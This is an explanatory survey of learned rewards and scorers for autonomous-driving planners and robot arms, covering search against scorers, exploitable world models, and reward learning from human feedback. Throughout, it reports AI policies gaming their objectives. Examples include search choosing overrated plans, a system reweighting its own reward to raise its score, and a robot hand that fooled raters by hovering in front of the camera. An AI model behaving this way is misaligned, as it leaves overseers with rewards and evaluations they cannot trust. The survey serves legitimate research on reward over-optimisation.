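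They also tested two safeguards for weaker scorers. The search stops early if the scorer's confidence in the elites falls below 80% of its starting value, and the car follows the new plan only if the planner's own scorer also rates it higher. When searching from DrivoR's plans, these safeguards raised the result from 24.7 to 54.2 with GTRS-A's scorer and from 40.1 to 54.8 with SparseDriveV2's. Both results are close to the 54.6 DrivoR achieves without a search, so the safeguards removed the harm but left almost no benefit. The final check also relied on DrivoR's scorer, which a developer with only a weak scorer would not have.

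Searching for the highest-scoring trajectory can improve the average result while making many individual plans worse. With DrivoR's scorer, TOAD did worse than the planner alone in 21% to 35% of the difficult scenes across three planners (DrivoR, Hydra-MDP and iPad). In 5% to 17% of scenes, the loss exceeded 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most losses were small reductions in progress, but the severe ones included leaving the road in narrow corridors and getting too close to other traffic.

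### Results in a closed loop

A search that exploits its scorer's errors might fail once its own plans determine what the car sees next. Xu and colleagues tested this in HUGSIM, a simulator that builds 3D scenes from real recordings and renders new camera images as the car moves. They added TOAD to DrivoR without adjusting it to the simulator. The overall score combines safety and comfort with the share of the route completed.

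| Source of the recordings | DrivoR | DrivoR with TOAD |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 39.7 | 49.9 |
| PandaSet | 35.1 | 38.0 |
| KITTI-360 | 17.7 | 18.4 |
| Waymo | 44.2 | 42.8 |

The car had fewer collisions on all four datasets and drove more comfortably. It completed less of the route on three of them, which suggests more cautious driving and explains the slightly lower score on Waymo.

These gains count against the view that optimising a learned driving reward always leads to exploitation. *DriveTTO*, by a separate team, reran TOAD on six planners and found that all six improved on both versions of NAVSIM, although DrivoR gained 1.1 points on the difficult test instead of 1.7. But HUGSIM checks much the same things as NAVSIM, including collisions, leaving the road and time margins. Neither result would reveal harm to a behaviour that both benchmarks leave out.

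### More candidates, worse choices

*DriveTTO*, published in November 2026, separates how good the available plans are from how good the choice between them is. For each of six planners, the experiment started with the planner's 64 highest-ranked proposals and added 960 variations with different endpoints, shapes, timings or controls. More than half of the variations came from short searches guided by DrivoR's scorer. The official evaluator then scored every plan to identify the best one.

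The table shows how the larger pool changed PDMS. The last column uses a second scorer, from a planner called ChainFlow, alongside DrivoR's.

| Planner | Best plan available | Plan chosen by one scorer | Plan chosen by two scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTRS | +1.47 | −1.49 | +0.36 |
| GTRS | +0.50 | −1.50 | −0.17 |
| Hydra-MDP | +0.49 | −1.75 | +0.04 |
| iPad | +0.36 | −1.88 | +0.08 |
| RAP-DINO | +0.45 | −1.49 | +0.33 |
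| DrivoR | +0.22 | −1.89 | +0.31 |

The larger pools contained better plans, but DrivoR's scorer chose worse ones for every planner. To see how this can happen, suppose a planner proposes plans A and B, and a search adds C and D.

| Plan | True score | Rating by scorer 1 | Rating by scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

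With only A and B available, scorer 1 correctly picks A. Adding C and D raises the best available score from 0.90 to 0.95, but scorer 1 now picks D, and the true score of its choice drops to 0.40. Scorer 1 rates A, B and C almost correctly, but one large overestimate, of D, is enough to change its choice.

As in the earlier bound on regret, the loss is at most the sum of the scorer's errors on the chosen plan and the best plan. The error is 0.57 for D, the chosen plan, and 0.04 for C, the best plan, so the loss can be at most 0.61. The actual loss is 0.55.

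*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the optimiser's curse from decision theory. Suppose several plans are all worth 0.8, and a scorer independently rates each one 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability, so that its rating of any given plan is right on average. If a planner picks the higher-rated of two plans, the rating of its choice is 0.05 too high on average, and with ten plans it is almost 0.1 too high. The chosen plan's rating is therefore a poor estimate of its quality, even when the plans are equally good and the choice does no harm.

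The thresholds in driving benchmarks make large errors more likely. In one scene in *DriveTTO*, moving the requested endpoint by 5 centimetres changed PDMS from 100 to 0. The scorer has to predict correctly, using camera images, where that drop occurs.

TOAD also relies on a single scorer, but its gains contrast with the results of the experiment on larger pools. One likely reason is that TOAD averages eight elites instead of following the highest-rated plan, so one badly overrated trajectory has less influence. Its penalty for departing from the planner's controls also excludes many unusual plans.

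### What a second scorer adds

A second scorer helps when its errors differ from those of the first. In the example above, the planner could require both scorers to rate a plan above A before replacing A with it. That rule would reject D, which scorer 2 rates below A, and the planner would choose C. But if scorer 2 also rated D at 0.95, the planner would choose D, the worst plan.

A cautious rule can look good just because it changes fewer plans, so *DriveTTO* compared the rules at the same number of changes. Using both scorers raised PDMS by 1.45 to 2.34 points over using DrivoR's alone. The second scorer helped both to rank the candidates and to decide whether to replace the current plan. Even so, the larger pool barely improved the final choice, and for GTRS it made the choice worse (last column of the first table in the previous section).

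The idea resembles a reward-model ensemble, in which developers train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, such as by taking the lowest. *DriveTTO* cites earlier work in which such ensembles reduced over-optimisation. But an ensemble protects only against errors that its members do not share. If every member learns from PDMS labels, for example, they will all fail to penalise wrong-way driving.

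The full search system in *DriveTTO* uses both scorers at several stages and raised PDMS from 94.88 to 95.51 on the standard NAVSIM test. ChainFlow alone had produced 198 plans that scored zero, usually because the car would crash or leave the road. The system repaired about 102 of them, but it also changed about 41 acceptable plans into ones that scored zero. Scores fell by more than 20 points in 118 of the 12,146 scenes, and the average in those scenes dropped from 92.5 to 40.5.

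Adding another check reduced these losses but also prevented repairs:

| Version | PDMS | Zeros repaired | New zeros | Scenes losing over 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.51 | 101.7 | 41.0 | 118 |
| Extra check early in the search | 95.39 | 51.7 | 16.3 | 52 |
| Extra check on the final plan | 95.06 | 10.7 | 3.3 | 21 |

The counts of zeros are averages over three runs. With the final check, the system rejected about nine in ten of the repairs it would otherwise have made, but 21 scenes still had large losses. The two scorers could not reliably distinguish a repair from a new mistake.

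The gains did not extend to eight groups of difficult scenes, where DrivoR scored higher alone (61.6) than with the full system (57.9) or with TOAD (56.5). Eight groups are too few to overturn the results on the whole test set, but the researchers chose their settings using evaluation scenes, so the overall gains need confirmation on new recordings. The full system also takes a median of 1.31 seconds per plan, and HUGSIM paused until each plan was finished, so the system's real-time performance is unknown.

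### Learned rewards during training

A search affects one plan at a time, while training on a learned reward changes the planner's behaviour everywhere. Developers therefore try to keep the planner close to the reward model's training data.

*IRL-VLA* first widens that data by training its reward model on human trajectories, the unfinished plans that the planner produces on the way to a final one, and simulated starts at different positions. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty and an imitation loss limit how far the planner departs from its earlier behaviour. The table shows results for different imitation loss weights on recorded scenes from the difficult NAVSIM test.

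| Training | EPDMS | No collision | On the road | Progress | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.4 | 98.3 | 92.4 | 83.9 | 76.0 |
| Imitation weight 1.0 | 73.9 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 96.7 | 69.3 |
| Imitation weight 0.5 | 74.9 | 96.9 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 72.4 |
| Imitation weight 0.1 | 73.4 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 69.8 |

The best setting gained only half a point. All three settings greatly increased progress, but the planner collided more, left the road more often and drove less consistently. The reward formula may have contributed. EPDMS multiplies the score by its safety gates, while the reward in *IRL-VLA* adds the predicted parts, so a collision may have lowered the reward in training less than it lowered the benchmark score. *IRL-VLA* describes the run with a weight of 0.1 as a collapse, but that run scored only one point lower than the planner did before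 reinforcement learning.

Another approach is to update the reward model as the planner changes. *EvaDrive* (Jiao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) alternates between the two, training each for five epochs at a time. The reward model learns to reproduce a simulator's measurements and to rate human driving above the planner's output. If the planner finds a bad plan that the reward model overrates, the next round of training can lower that plan's rating. An imitation loss and a KL penalty again keep the planner near its starting point.

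Adding this adversarial training raised PDMS from 94.2 to 94.9. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the planner completed 40% of routes successfully, the highest rate among the planners compared. Those tests did not include the same planner without adversarial training, so they do not show how much the training contributed. One risk is that the training also lowers the reward model's ratings of good plans that no human drove.

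Jiao and colleagues also tried learning the reward's weights for safety, comfort and efficiency during training. This let the system raise its score by changing the weights, which is easier than driving better. The system shifted the weights towards whatever reduced the training loss most easily, and the planner's outputs lost their variety. The researchers went back to setting the weights by hand.

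### Searching inside a world model

Some systems also learn a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after a sequence of actions. The reward model then judges the predicted scene. In the merging example, the world model might predict whether the lorry slows down when the car pulls out. Training inside a world model avoids crashes on real roads, but the planner can then exploit errors in the predicted scene as well as errors in the reward.

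*DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) limits both by restricting which trajectories the planner may try. It starts with 8,192 trajectories and keeps those that end within 10 metres lengthways, 5 metres sideways and 20 degrees in heading of the human driver's endpoint. It then selects 256 of these with a wide range of sideways offsets, so that the reward model's inputs include bad driving as well as good. The planner explores only trajectories from this set, and an imitation loss and a KL penalty constrain it further.

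This training raised EPDMS on the standard test from 85.1 to 87.7. When Yang and colleagues replaced the restricted set with two other ways of generating trajectories, the scores were 86.6 and 87.0, still above the starting planner's. They attribute the smaller gains to jagged trajectories, which they say cause the world model to predict false scenes and the reward model to misjudge them, but they did not measure these errors separately.

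*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that restrictions can reduce this problem but rarely remove it. A world model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. For example, if a world model predicts that lorries always brake for merging cars, merging ahead of a lorry looks better than merging behind it, but may be worse on a real road.

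The conclusion matches the one for hackable rewards, but the earlier proof does not carry over. That proof relies on the average return being a weighted sum of rewards, and the return depends on the world model in a more complicated way. The paper gives a more general proof that covers both cases, based on how a policy's value changes with its action probabilities. If policies can adjust these probabilities freely, some small change to a policy will raise its value in the world model and lower it in the real world, or the reverse, unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This remains true if developers consider only nearly optimal policies. Unlike with rewards, limiting the planner to a finite set of policies does not guarantee that a safe but imperfect world model exists.

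Small reversals in the ranking may not matter, so the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. Let ε be the largest reversal that developers will accept, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model assigns to the wrong next situation, over all situations and actions. No reversal can exceed ε in both the model and the real world if the planning horizon is at most

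H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so it describes how quickly later rewards lose importance and is not a strict cut-off. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 7.8 steps, or just under four seconds if each step lasts half a second. Extending it to ten seconds, about 2.6 times as long, would require reducing δ to about 0.0013, which means making the model more than seven times as accurate.

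The formula is hard to apply to real driving because δ depends on the world model's worst error in any situation. If the world model is completely wrong in one situation, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 1.5 steps, even if the car would almost never encounter that situation. The proof also assumes a finite number of situations and actions. It is a reason to keep planning horizons short, but it can't be used to certify that a particular planner is safe.

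Better data can reduce the errors themselves. Qu and colleagues point out that recordings of competent drivers rarely show what happens after a mistake, so a world model has little basis for predicting it. Their system collects failures in simulation, using poorly trained drivers and deliberate disturbances to cause crashes. An expert policy labels every situation along the way with the action it would have taken and how promising the situation was.

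A model can learn the wrong relationship even from data with many crashes. Hard braking often occurs just before a collision, so a network that predicts collisions may learn that braking makes them more likely. A planner using that prediction would avoid braking when it was most necessary. Qu and colleagues correct this by creating a copy of each recorded action sequence with harder braking and penalising the network if it predicts a higher risk for the copy. In closed-loop simulation, their planner completed 95% of the route on average, more than any method they compared it with, although it received an exact overhead view of the scene instead of camera images.

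## What goes wrong when the reward is learned from people?

People show what they want from a car by driving, comparing clips, rating plans, taking the wheel from it and writing reward functions by hand. Each of these is evidence about the true objective but can mislead a reward model in its own way.

Early researchers tested reward learning in simple driving simulators. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2004) used inverse reinforcement learning to find policies that roughly matched how often a demonstrator collided and used each lane. One demonstrated style was to hit as many cars as possible, and the method reproduced it. Dorsa Sadigh and co-authors (2017) instead asked people to compare pairs of simulated drives. Their method generated pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining candidate rewards.

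### Demonstrations that include bad driving

The Boltzmann model of imperfect drivers allows for random mistakes in demonstrations but not for shared bad habits, such as following too closely.

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched a public dataset for moments when human drivers scored poorly on parts of EPDMS. Annotators then judged whether the driving was reasonable in its context, and labelled 15.3% of 33,577 two-second windows as failures. Because the search selected low-scoring moments, this is not a failure rate for ordinary driving. Still, a method that treats every recording as good driving would learn from those failures. Filtering out all low-scoring driving would remove them, but it would also discard the 84.7% of windows that annotators found reasonable.

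### What people judge when they compare clips

Under the standard assumption, people favour the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. When actions have predictable results, this shortfall, the regret of a clip, is

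regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V is the return that the best possible driving would earn from that point on. Both models use the Bradley–Terry logistic formula, but one applies it to the partial return and the other to the negative of the regret.

The two models differ on a pair of clips from the paper. In one, a fast car heads for a brick wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the other, a car about to hit the wall avoids a crash but gets scraped. Suppose the reward is −1 for a scrape, −10 for a crash and 0 for everything else.

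| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| V(start) | 0 | −1 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| V(end) | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 10) = 10 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

Under the partial-return model, a rater picks the car heading for the wall with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 0.73. Under the regret model, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^10), or about 1 in 22,000.

Most people would presumably choose the escape. If a developer fits the partial-return model to that choice, the learned reward will give the escape the higher total. Training can do this by penalising the approach to the wall, which may do little harm, or by rewarding the scrape, which would teach the car to touch walls.

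The partial-return and regret models can also make different predictions about uneventful clips. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1. Two clips, each two steps long, both have a partial return of −2, but one moves towards the goal and the other moves away. The partial-return model predicts an even split. The clip that moves away has a regret of 4, because it wastes two steps and two more are needed to undo them, so the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the other clip.

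The partial return model can fail to determine even whether a car should reach its destination. Suppose a car loses 1 point per second until it arrives. Adding 2 points per second to the reward raises the totals of two five-second clips on the road equally, so the predicted preference between them stays the same. But the car now gains 1 point per second on the road, so its best policy is never to arrive. Knox and colleagues report that this problem caused dramatic failures in their experiments. They prove that with unlimited comparisons, the regret model always recovers a reward with the right optimal policies.

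They also collected preferences from online workers in a grid-based delivery game. The regret model predicted these choices better than partial return did, and led to policies that fitted people's interests better. But the game is simple, and the model assumes that raters can recognise the best decision, which is harder in heavy traffic. The regret model is also harder to train, because the value of the best possible driving changes whenever the reward changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that partial return remains appealing because it is simpler, and explores the alternative of influencing people's answers to fit the model.

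### Ratings and the Rater Feedback Score

People can rate how good a plan is, not just which of two is better. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recorded scenes with rare events, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. For each rated scene, a model generates up to 64 trajectories and an automatic filter usually reduces them to fewer than 12. Trained raters choose three, including at least one good one, and score each from 0 to 10.

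Each trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A trajectory with a single safety problem can therefore score 8, above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe trajectory. Raters may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults.

The Rater Feedback Score compares a planner's trajectory with the three rated ones at three and five seconds. For each rated trajectory, it calculates

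score = rating × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

Here e is the larger of the forward and sideways distances from the rated trajectory, after each is divided by its tolerance. At 11 m/s or more, the tolerances are 4 metres forward and 1 metre sideways at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. They shrink by half at low speeds. The metric keeps the highest of the three scores at each time, averages the two scores kept, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

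Suppose raters gave the merge behind the lorry a 9. Another plan is 1.5 metres to the side of that trajectory at three seconds and 5 metres ahead of it at five seconds. The plan scores 9 × 0.1^0.5 = 2.8 at three seconds and the full 9 at five seconds, so its average is 5.9.

Because of the tolerances and the minimum score, different plans can score the same. The metric has no collision check, so those extra 5 metres don't lower the score even if they make the car hit the back of the lorry. A plan that turns right when all the rated trajectories turn left gets 4, and so does one that exactly follows a trajectory rated 1. Training on this metric would not favour either plan over the other.

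Raters sometimes prefer other driving to the recorded driving, which averages 8.13 on this score, according to *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. Among 19 leaderboard entries, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the score and closeness to the recorded path.

### Closing two loopholes in the score

As described earlier, a planner could exploit this score by moving erratically between the scored times or by matching the easiest rated trajectory. The training reward in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* therefore covers every second from one to five and replaces the maximum with a weighted sum:

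score at one time = Σ wₚ × yₚ × dₚ, where wₚ = e^(τ yₚ) / Σ e^(τ y_q)

For rated trajectory p, yₚ is the rating and dₚ is the original formula's distance factor, which is 1 within the tolerances. The weights wₚ depend only on the ratings, and a higher τ shifts more weight to the highest-rated trajectory.

If the ratings are 10, 6 and 4 and τ is 0.3, the weights are 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. When the three trajectories are far apart, a plan that matches the best one scores 6.8 and a plan that matches the second scores 1.2. Under the original maximum they would score 10 and 6, so the revised reward favors the best trajectory much more strongly.

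The table shows the best score achieved with each version of the reward on 100 scenes kept out of training. The planner started at 7.696.

| How the reward combines rated trajectories | Times scored | τ | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 and 5 s | – | 7.990 |
| Maximum | Every second | – | 7.965 |
| Equal weights | Every second | – | 7.834 |
| Weights from ratings | 3 and 5 s | 1.0 | 8.147 |
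| Weights from ratings | Every second | 1.0 | 8.130 |
| Weights from ratings | Every second | 0.5 | 8.097 |
| Weights from ratings | Every second | 0.3 | 8.211 |

The gain came from the weights, and scoring at more times did not help by itself. However, the evaluation used the standard score, which ignores motion between three and five seconds, so it could not detect most of the improvement the extra times were meant to bring. The experimenters also picked each run's best moment using the same 100 scenes, which makes small differences unreliable.

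The weighted sum may also create a loophole by scoring an unsafe plan above safe ones. Suppose that, five seconds into the plan, two trajectories rated 10 pass an obstacle, one 1.5 metres to its left and the other 1.5 metres to its right. A plan that drives straight at the obstacle is within 1.8 metres of both trajectories, so it earns both shares of the reward in full. A plan that follows one of the safe trajectories earns that trajectory's full share but only part of the other's.

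### Where human preferences disagree with the rules

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for scenes where EPDMS might misjudge human driving. Human drivers average only 0.87 for both progress and lane keeping on the standard NAVSIM test when scored without the usual allowance for violations that the human driver also committed. The researchers paired human trajectories with alternatives from a fixed list, and one researcher chose the better trajectory in each of 1,166 test pairs.

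In many of the pairs, one trajectory scores higher on lane keeping and the other on progress. Suppose a driver moves partly out of the lane to pass a stopped van, scoring 0.9 for progress, 0 for lane keeping and full marks for the rest. The total score is (5 × 0.9 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.844. A plan that stays in the lane behind the van, with 0.6 for progress and full marks otherwise, scores 0.875, so EPDMS ranks it higher. Across all the pairs with this trade-off, the annotator preferred the human trajectory 91.7% of the time.

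In the other pairs, the human driver made less progress than the alternative, and both got full scores on every other measure. EPDMS always scores the faster plan higher in such pairs, but the annotator preferred the human's more cautious driving in 60.4% of them.

*DriveCritic* trains a vision-language model to choose between two trajectories. It receives camera images, a map and the scores for progress and lane keeping. Sun and colleagues later tested their own system on only the pairs with a clear preference. Their system uses a vision-language model to decide which EPDMS rules matter in a scene, and ordinary code to apply them. For example, it can ignore lane keeping when a car has to pass a stopped van.

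| Method | Accuracy on 1,166 pairs | Accuracy on the remaining 862 |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5, without extra training | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge | – | 82.8% |
| Always choosing the human trajectory | 78.2% | 70.5% |

The researchers selected scenes where they expected EPDMS to fail, so its low accuracy does not show that it is usually wrong. DriveCritic was slightly less accurate on the full set than always choosing the human trajectory would have been. Its training labels assumed that the human trajectory was better in every pair that set lane keeping against progress, so the model may have partly learned to recognise human driving. Swapping the order of the two trajectories also changed its choice in 18% of pairs, although a consistent ranking would not depend on order.

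Raters also have trouble judging what they can't see. Song and colleagues left comfort out of their analysis because it is hard to assess by eye. Raters can also reward behavior that only looks correct, as when a simulated robot hand hovered between an object and the camera and seemed to be grasping it.

### Takeovers that come too late or for no good reason

When a driver takes over from an automated car, the log records what the car was doing, when the driver intervened and what happened next. These records don't reliably show that the car was wrong or that the driver was right, for reasons Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving While Deployed*.

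A driver may take over even when the car's plan was reasonable, and a planner that learns from this will avoid a good manoeuvre. A driver may also react too late. If a car drifts towards a cyclist for three seconds before the driver swerves, a planner that copies the recording learns to drift for three seconds and then swerve.

Ren and colleagues collected 11,162 takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, and used them in four steps:

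1. For each moment, they generated alternative trajectories. Some moved the driver's correction forward by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and others were the planner's own 32 plans with random variations.
2. They trained a scorer to favour the alternative closest to the recorded driving. In the six seconds before a takeover, they gave this goal a tenth of its usual weight and also trained the scorer to rate the recorded path below the alternatives as a group.
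3. In those six seconds, they replaced the recorded path with the highest-rated alternative if its rating was more than 0.1 higher.
4. They trained the planner to imitate the resulting paths.

The second step treats a takeover as a sign that something was wrong with the recorded path, but does not assume that any particular alternative was right. The table shows the share of 587 difficult simulated scenes that each version completed successfully.

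| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the planner already in the cars) | 70.9% |
| Imitate the recordings | 75.3% |
| Raise the scorer's rating directly | 77.3% |
| Imitate the corrected paths | 81.6% |

Using the scorer to correct the training data worked better than training the planner to raise the scorer's rating. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on the rating leads the planner to produce trajectories unlike those the scorer learned from, a distribution shift that also affects other learned rewards. In a separate comparison, treating the recorded takeover as the preferred half of each pair reduced the success rate from 81.4% to 76.3%, and replacing the recorded path whenever any alternative scored higher reduced it to 79.4%.

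Success in these tests meant passing automated checks, mainly for collisions. A car that braked unnecessarily could still pass, so the results are little evidence of whether the scorer learned to recognise needless takeovers. The other vehicles also repeated their recorded motion and did not react to the car.

Developers also have to decide how much of the drive a takeover applies to. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) predicts where the car would have gone without the takeover and assumes that the driver's correction would still be better at each of the next few steps. A longer prediction covers more of the dangerous situations, but the labels become less reliable. For example, steering left may be correct at the moment of the takeover but wrong two seconds later, when the car has reached the edge of the road.

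### A designer's reward as evidence

Designers who write a reward by hand check that it works in the situations they have in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that the reward is evidence about what they want in those situations and should not bind the robot elsewhere. Their method infers which true rewards could have led a reasonably competent designer to write the one that the robot received:

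P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The designer wrote the weights w̃, and w is a candidate for the true weights. φ̃ lists the average amount of each feature, such as distance or time on grass, that a robot accumulates when it follows w̃ in the training environment. So w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is the true reward. P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand, and a higher β means more trust in the designer. Z(w) is the sum of e^(β w·φ) over the behaviours that all the other possible designs would have produced, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just by giving every behaviour a high value.

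In the paper's main example, a robot crosses a map to reach a target. The designer prefers dirt paths to grass and never thinks of lava, which isn't on the training map. The entry for lava in φ̃ is 0, so every weight for lava explains the designer's choice equally well. The robot learns nothing about lava from the reward, and the method makes that uncertainty explicit.

The robot then chooses the route with the best result under the worst plausible reward. Suppose each square subtracts 1 point, the direct route has five squares, two of them lava, and a detour has nine squares and no lava. Under the designer's reward, the direct route scores −5 and the detour −9, so a robot that follows it literally would cross the lava. If the plausible extra values for a lava square are 2, 0 and −10, the direct route could score as low as −25, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

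In simulated tests, cautious robots entered lava less often than robots that took their reward function literally, even when their inputs included no feature for lava. The task became much harder for both when a classifier first sorted every square into a known type, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The same caution makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which plan looks best, even though it doesn't affect ordinary planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that rewards have to be weighted sums of features, that the method has to solve a slow planning problem for each candidate reward, and that its model of designers doesn't account for systematic mistakes.

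Deciding what counts as unfamiliar would also be difficult in driving, because almost every road scene is new in some respect. Stopping on a motorway because of an unfamiliar lorry could be more dangerous than driving on.

### One reward for people who disagree

A reward model that accurately learns people's preferences may still depart from what its developers intended. In the collision study by Mbrice and colleagues, the two raters broke the rule of minimising casualties by favouring actions that sacrificed the car's occupants. The trained policy never swerved left, although this was correct under the rule in half of the scenarios. Whether the learned reward was misaligned depends on whether the true objective was the rule or the raters' judgement. Two raters are also too few to show what other people would choose.

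Combining answers from many raters can hide their disagreement. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer merging behind the lorry and 40% always prefer merging ahead. A Bradley–Terry model fits these answers with a reward difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. It would learn the same difference if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose to merge behind 60% of the time. A car that always merges behind would go against the wishes of 40% of the first group every time, but hardly anyone in the second group would mind. Collecting more answers will not distinguish the two groups unless developers record who gave each one.

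Current driving datasets contain little evidence of how common such disagreement is. Song and colleagues used one annotator for their test set, did not measure agreement between raters and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, so their model's accuracy figures describe the clearer cases. Any measure of agreement with people also depends on whose judgments developers choose. One such measure is the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares a reward's ranking of trajectories with a person's.

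Separate rewards for different driving styles would avoid some of these compromises. StyleDrive, a benchmark by Song and colleagues, adjusts parts of EPDMS to match the driving style annotated for each scene. Separate rewards suit choices that mainly affect the passenger, such as how gently the car brakes. But the gap the car leaves in front of a lorry also affects the lorry driver, who has no say in the passenger's settings.

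## What do robots other than cars show?

Experiments with robot arms also produce learned rewards that are accurate on test data but lead to bad behaviour. The cause is easier to find than in driving, because researchers usually know the correct reward, can repeat a task hundreds of times and can remove one feature to see what changes.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies for simulated robots and video games using people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. While each policy trained against the current reward model, people compared pairs of clips from that training, and the researchers kept refitting the reward model to those comparisons. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons per task performed nearly as well as those trained on the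 true reward.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the simulated robot hand mentioned earlier learned to stay between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. This fooled the people comparing the clips, so the reward model could not have prevented the failure.

A camera image shows the direction of each point but not its distance. Suppose an object is 1 metre from the camera. A hand 20 centimetres in front of the object, on the same line of sight, appears in the same place as a hand closed around it and looks only 25% larger. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the failure to the use of a single camera viewpoint.

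The labels were wrong here, so even a reward model that fitted them perfectly would have rewarded the empty hand. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

### Why early labels are not enough

Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never scored, so the same rally went on endlessly. They explain that a policy reaches different situations as it learns, and a reward model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. They conclude that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

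In the racing game Enduro, a policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with the other cars. Changes in the background still disrupted its driving, although they were irrelevant to the task.

### Accurate rewards, failed tasks

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied how irrelevant or misleading features enter a learned reward. They took policies that performed well and made them act randomly between 0% and 100% of the time, which gave 324 trajectories of varying quality. They then compared every pair of trajectories, 52,326 pairs in all, and labelled the one with the higher true reward as better, so the labels contained no human error.

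| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move the tip of an arm to a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding: bring food to a person's mouth | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching: scratch a spot on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the successful policy trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation does not explain these failures. In Feeding, the total learned rewards were 277 and 124.

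The Feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's face and behind their head. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward includes a term like −|d|, which falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories stayed in front of the face, where −|d| and d are equal. For example, a spoon 5 centimetres in front of the mouth scores −5 either way. A spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth should score −20, but a model that has learned d gives it +20.

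The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Its true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. In the training data, faster rotation happened to go with slightly higher rewards. If the model adds 0.01 points per unit of speed, a speed of 10 adds a negligible 0.1, but a speed of 1,000 adds 10, which can outweigh everything else.

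More data helped in some tasks but not others. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, success in Feeding increased from 6% to 60%, while Itch Scratching never got above about 1%. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the learned reward was roughly correct with 7,140 comparisons or more. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

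### What makes the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues use the term "distractors" for inputs that have no effect on the true reward. Removing all of them from the Reacher task greatly improved the policy, and each one left in made it worse. Removing them did not help in the Feeding task, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also uses.

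Larger reward models were not reliably better. With the largest dataset, they steadily improved the policy in Feeding, but in Reacher the improvement reversed, and the largest model produced a worse policy than the smallest.

Label noise from each of two simulated raters made the resulting policy much worse, even though the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. One rater occasionally preferred the worse trajectory, which mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. The other skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad.

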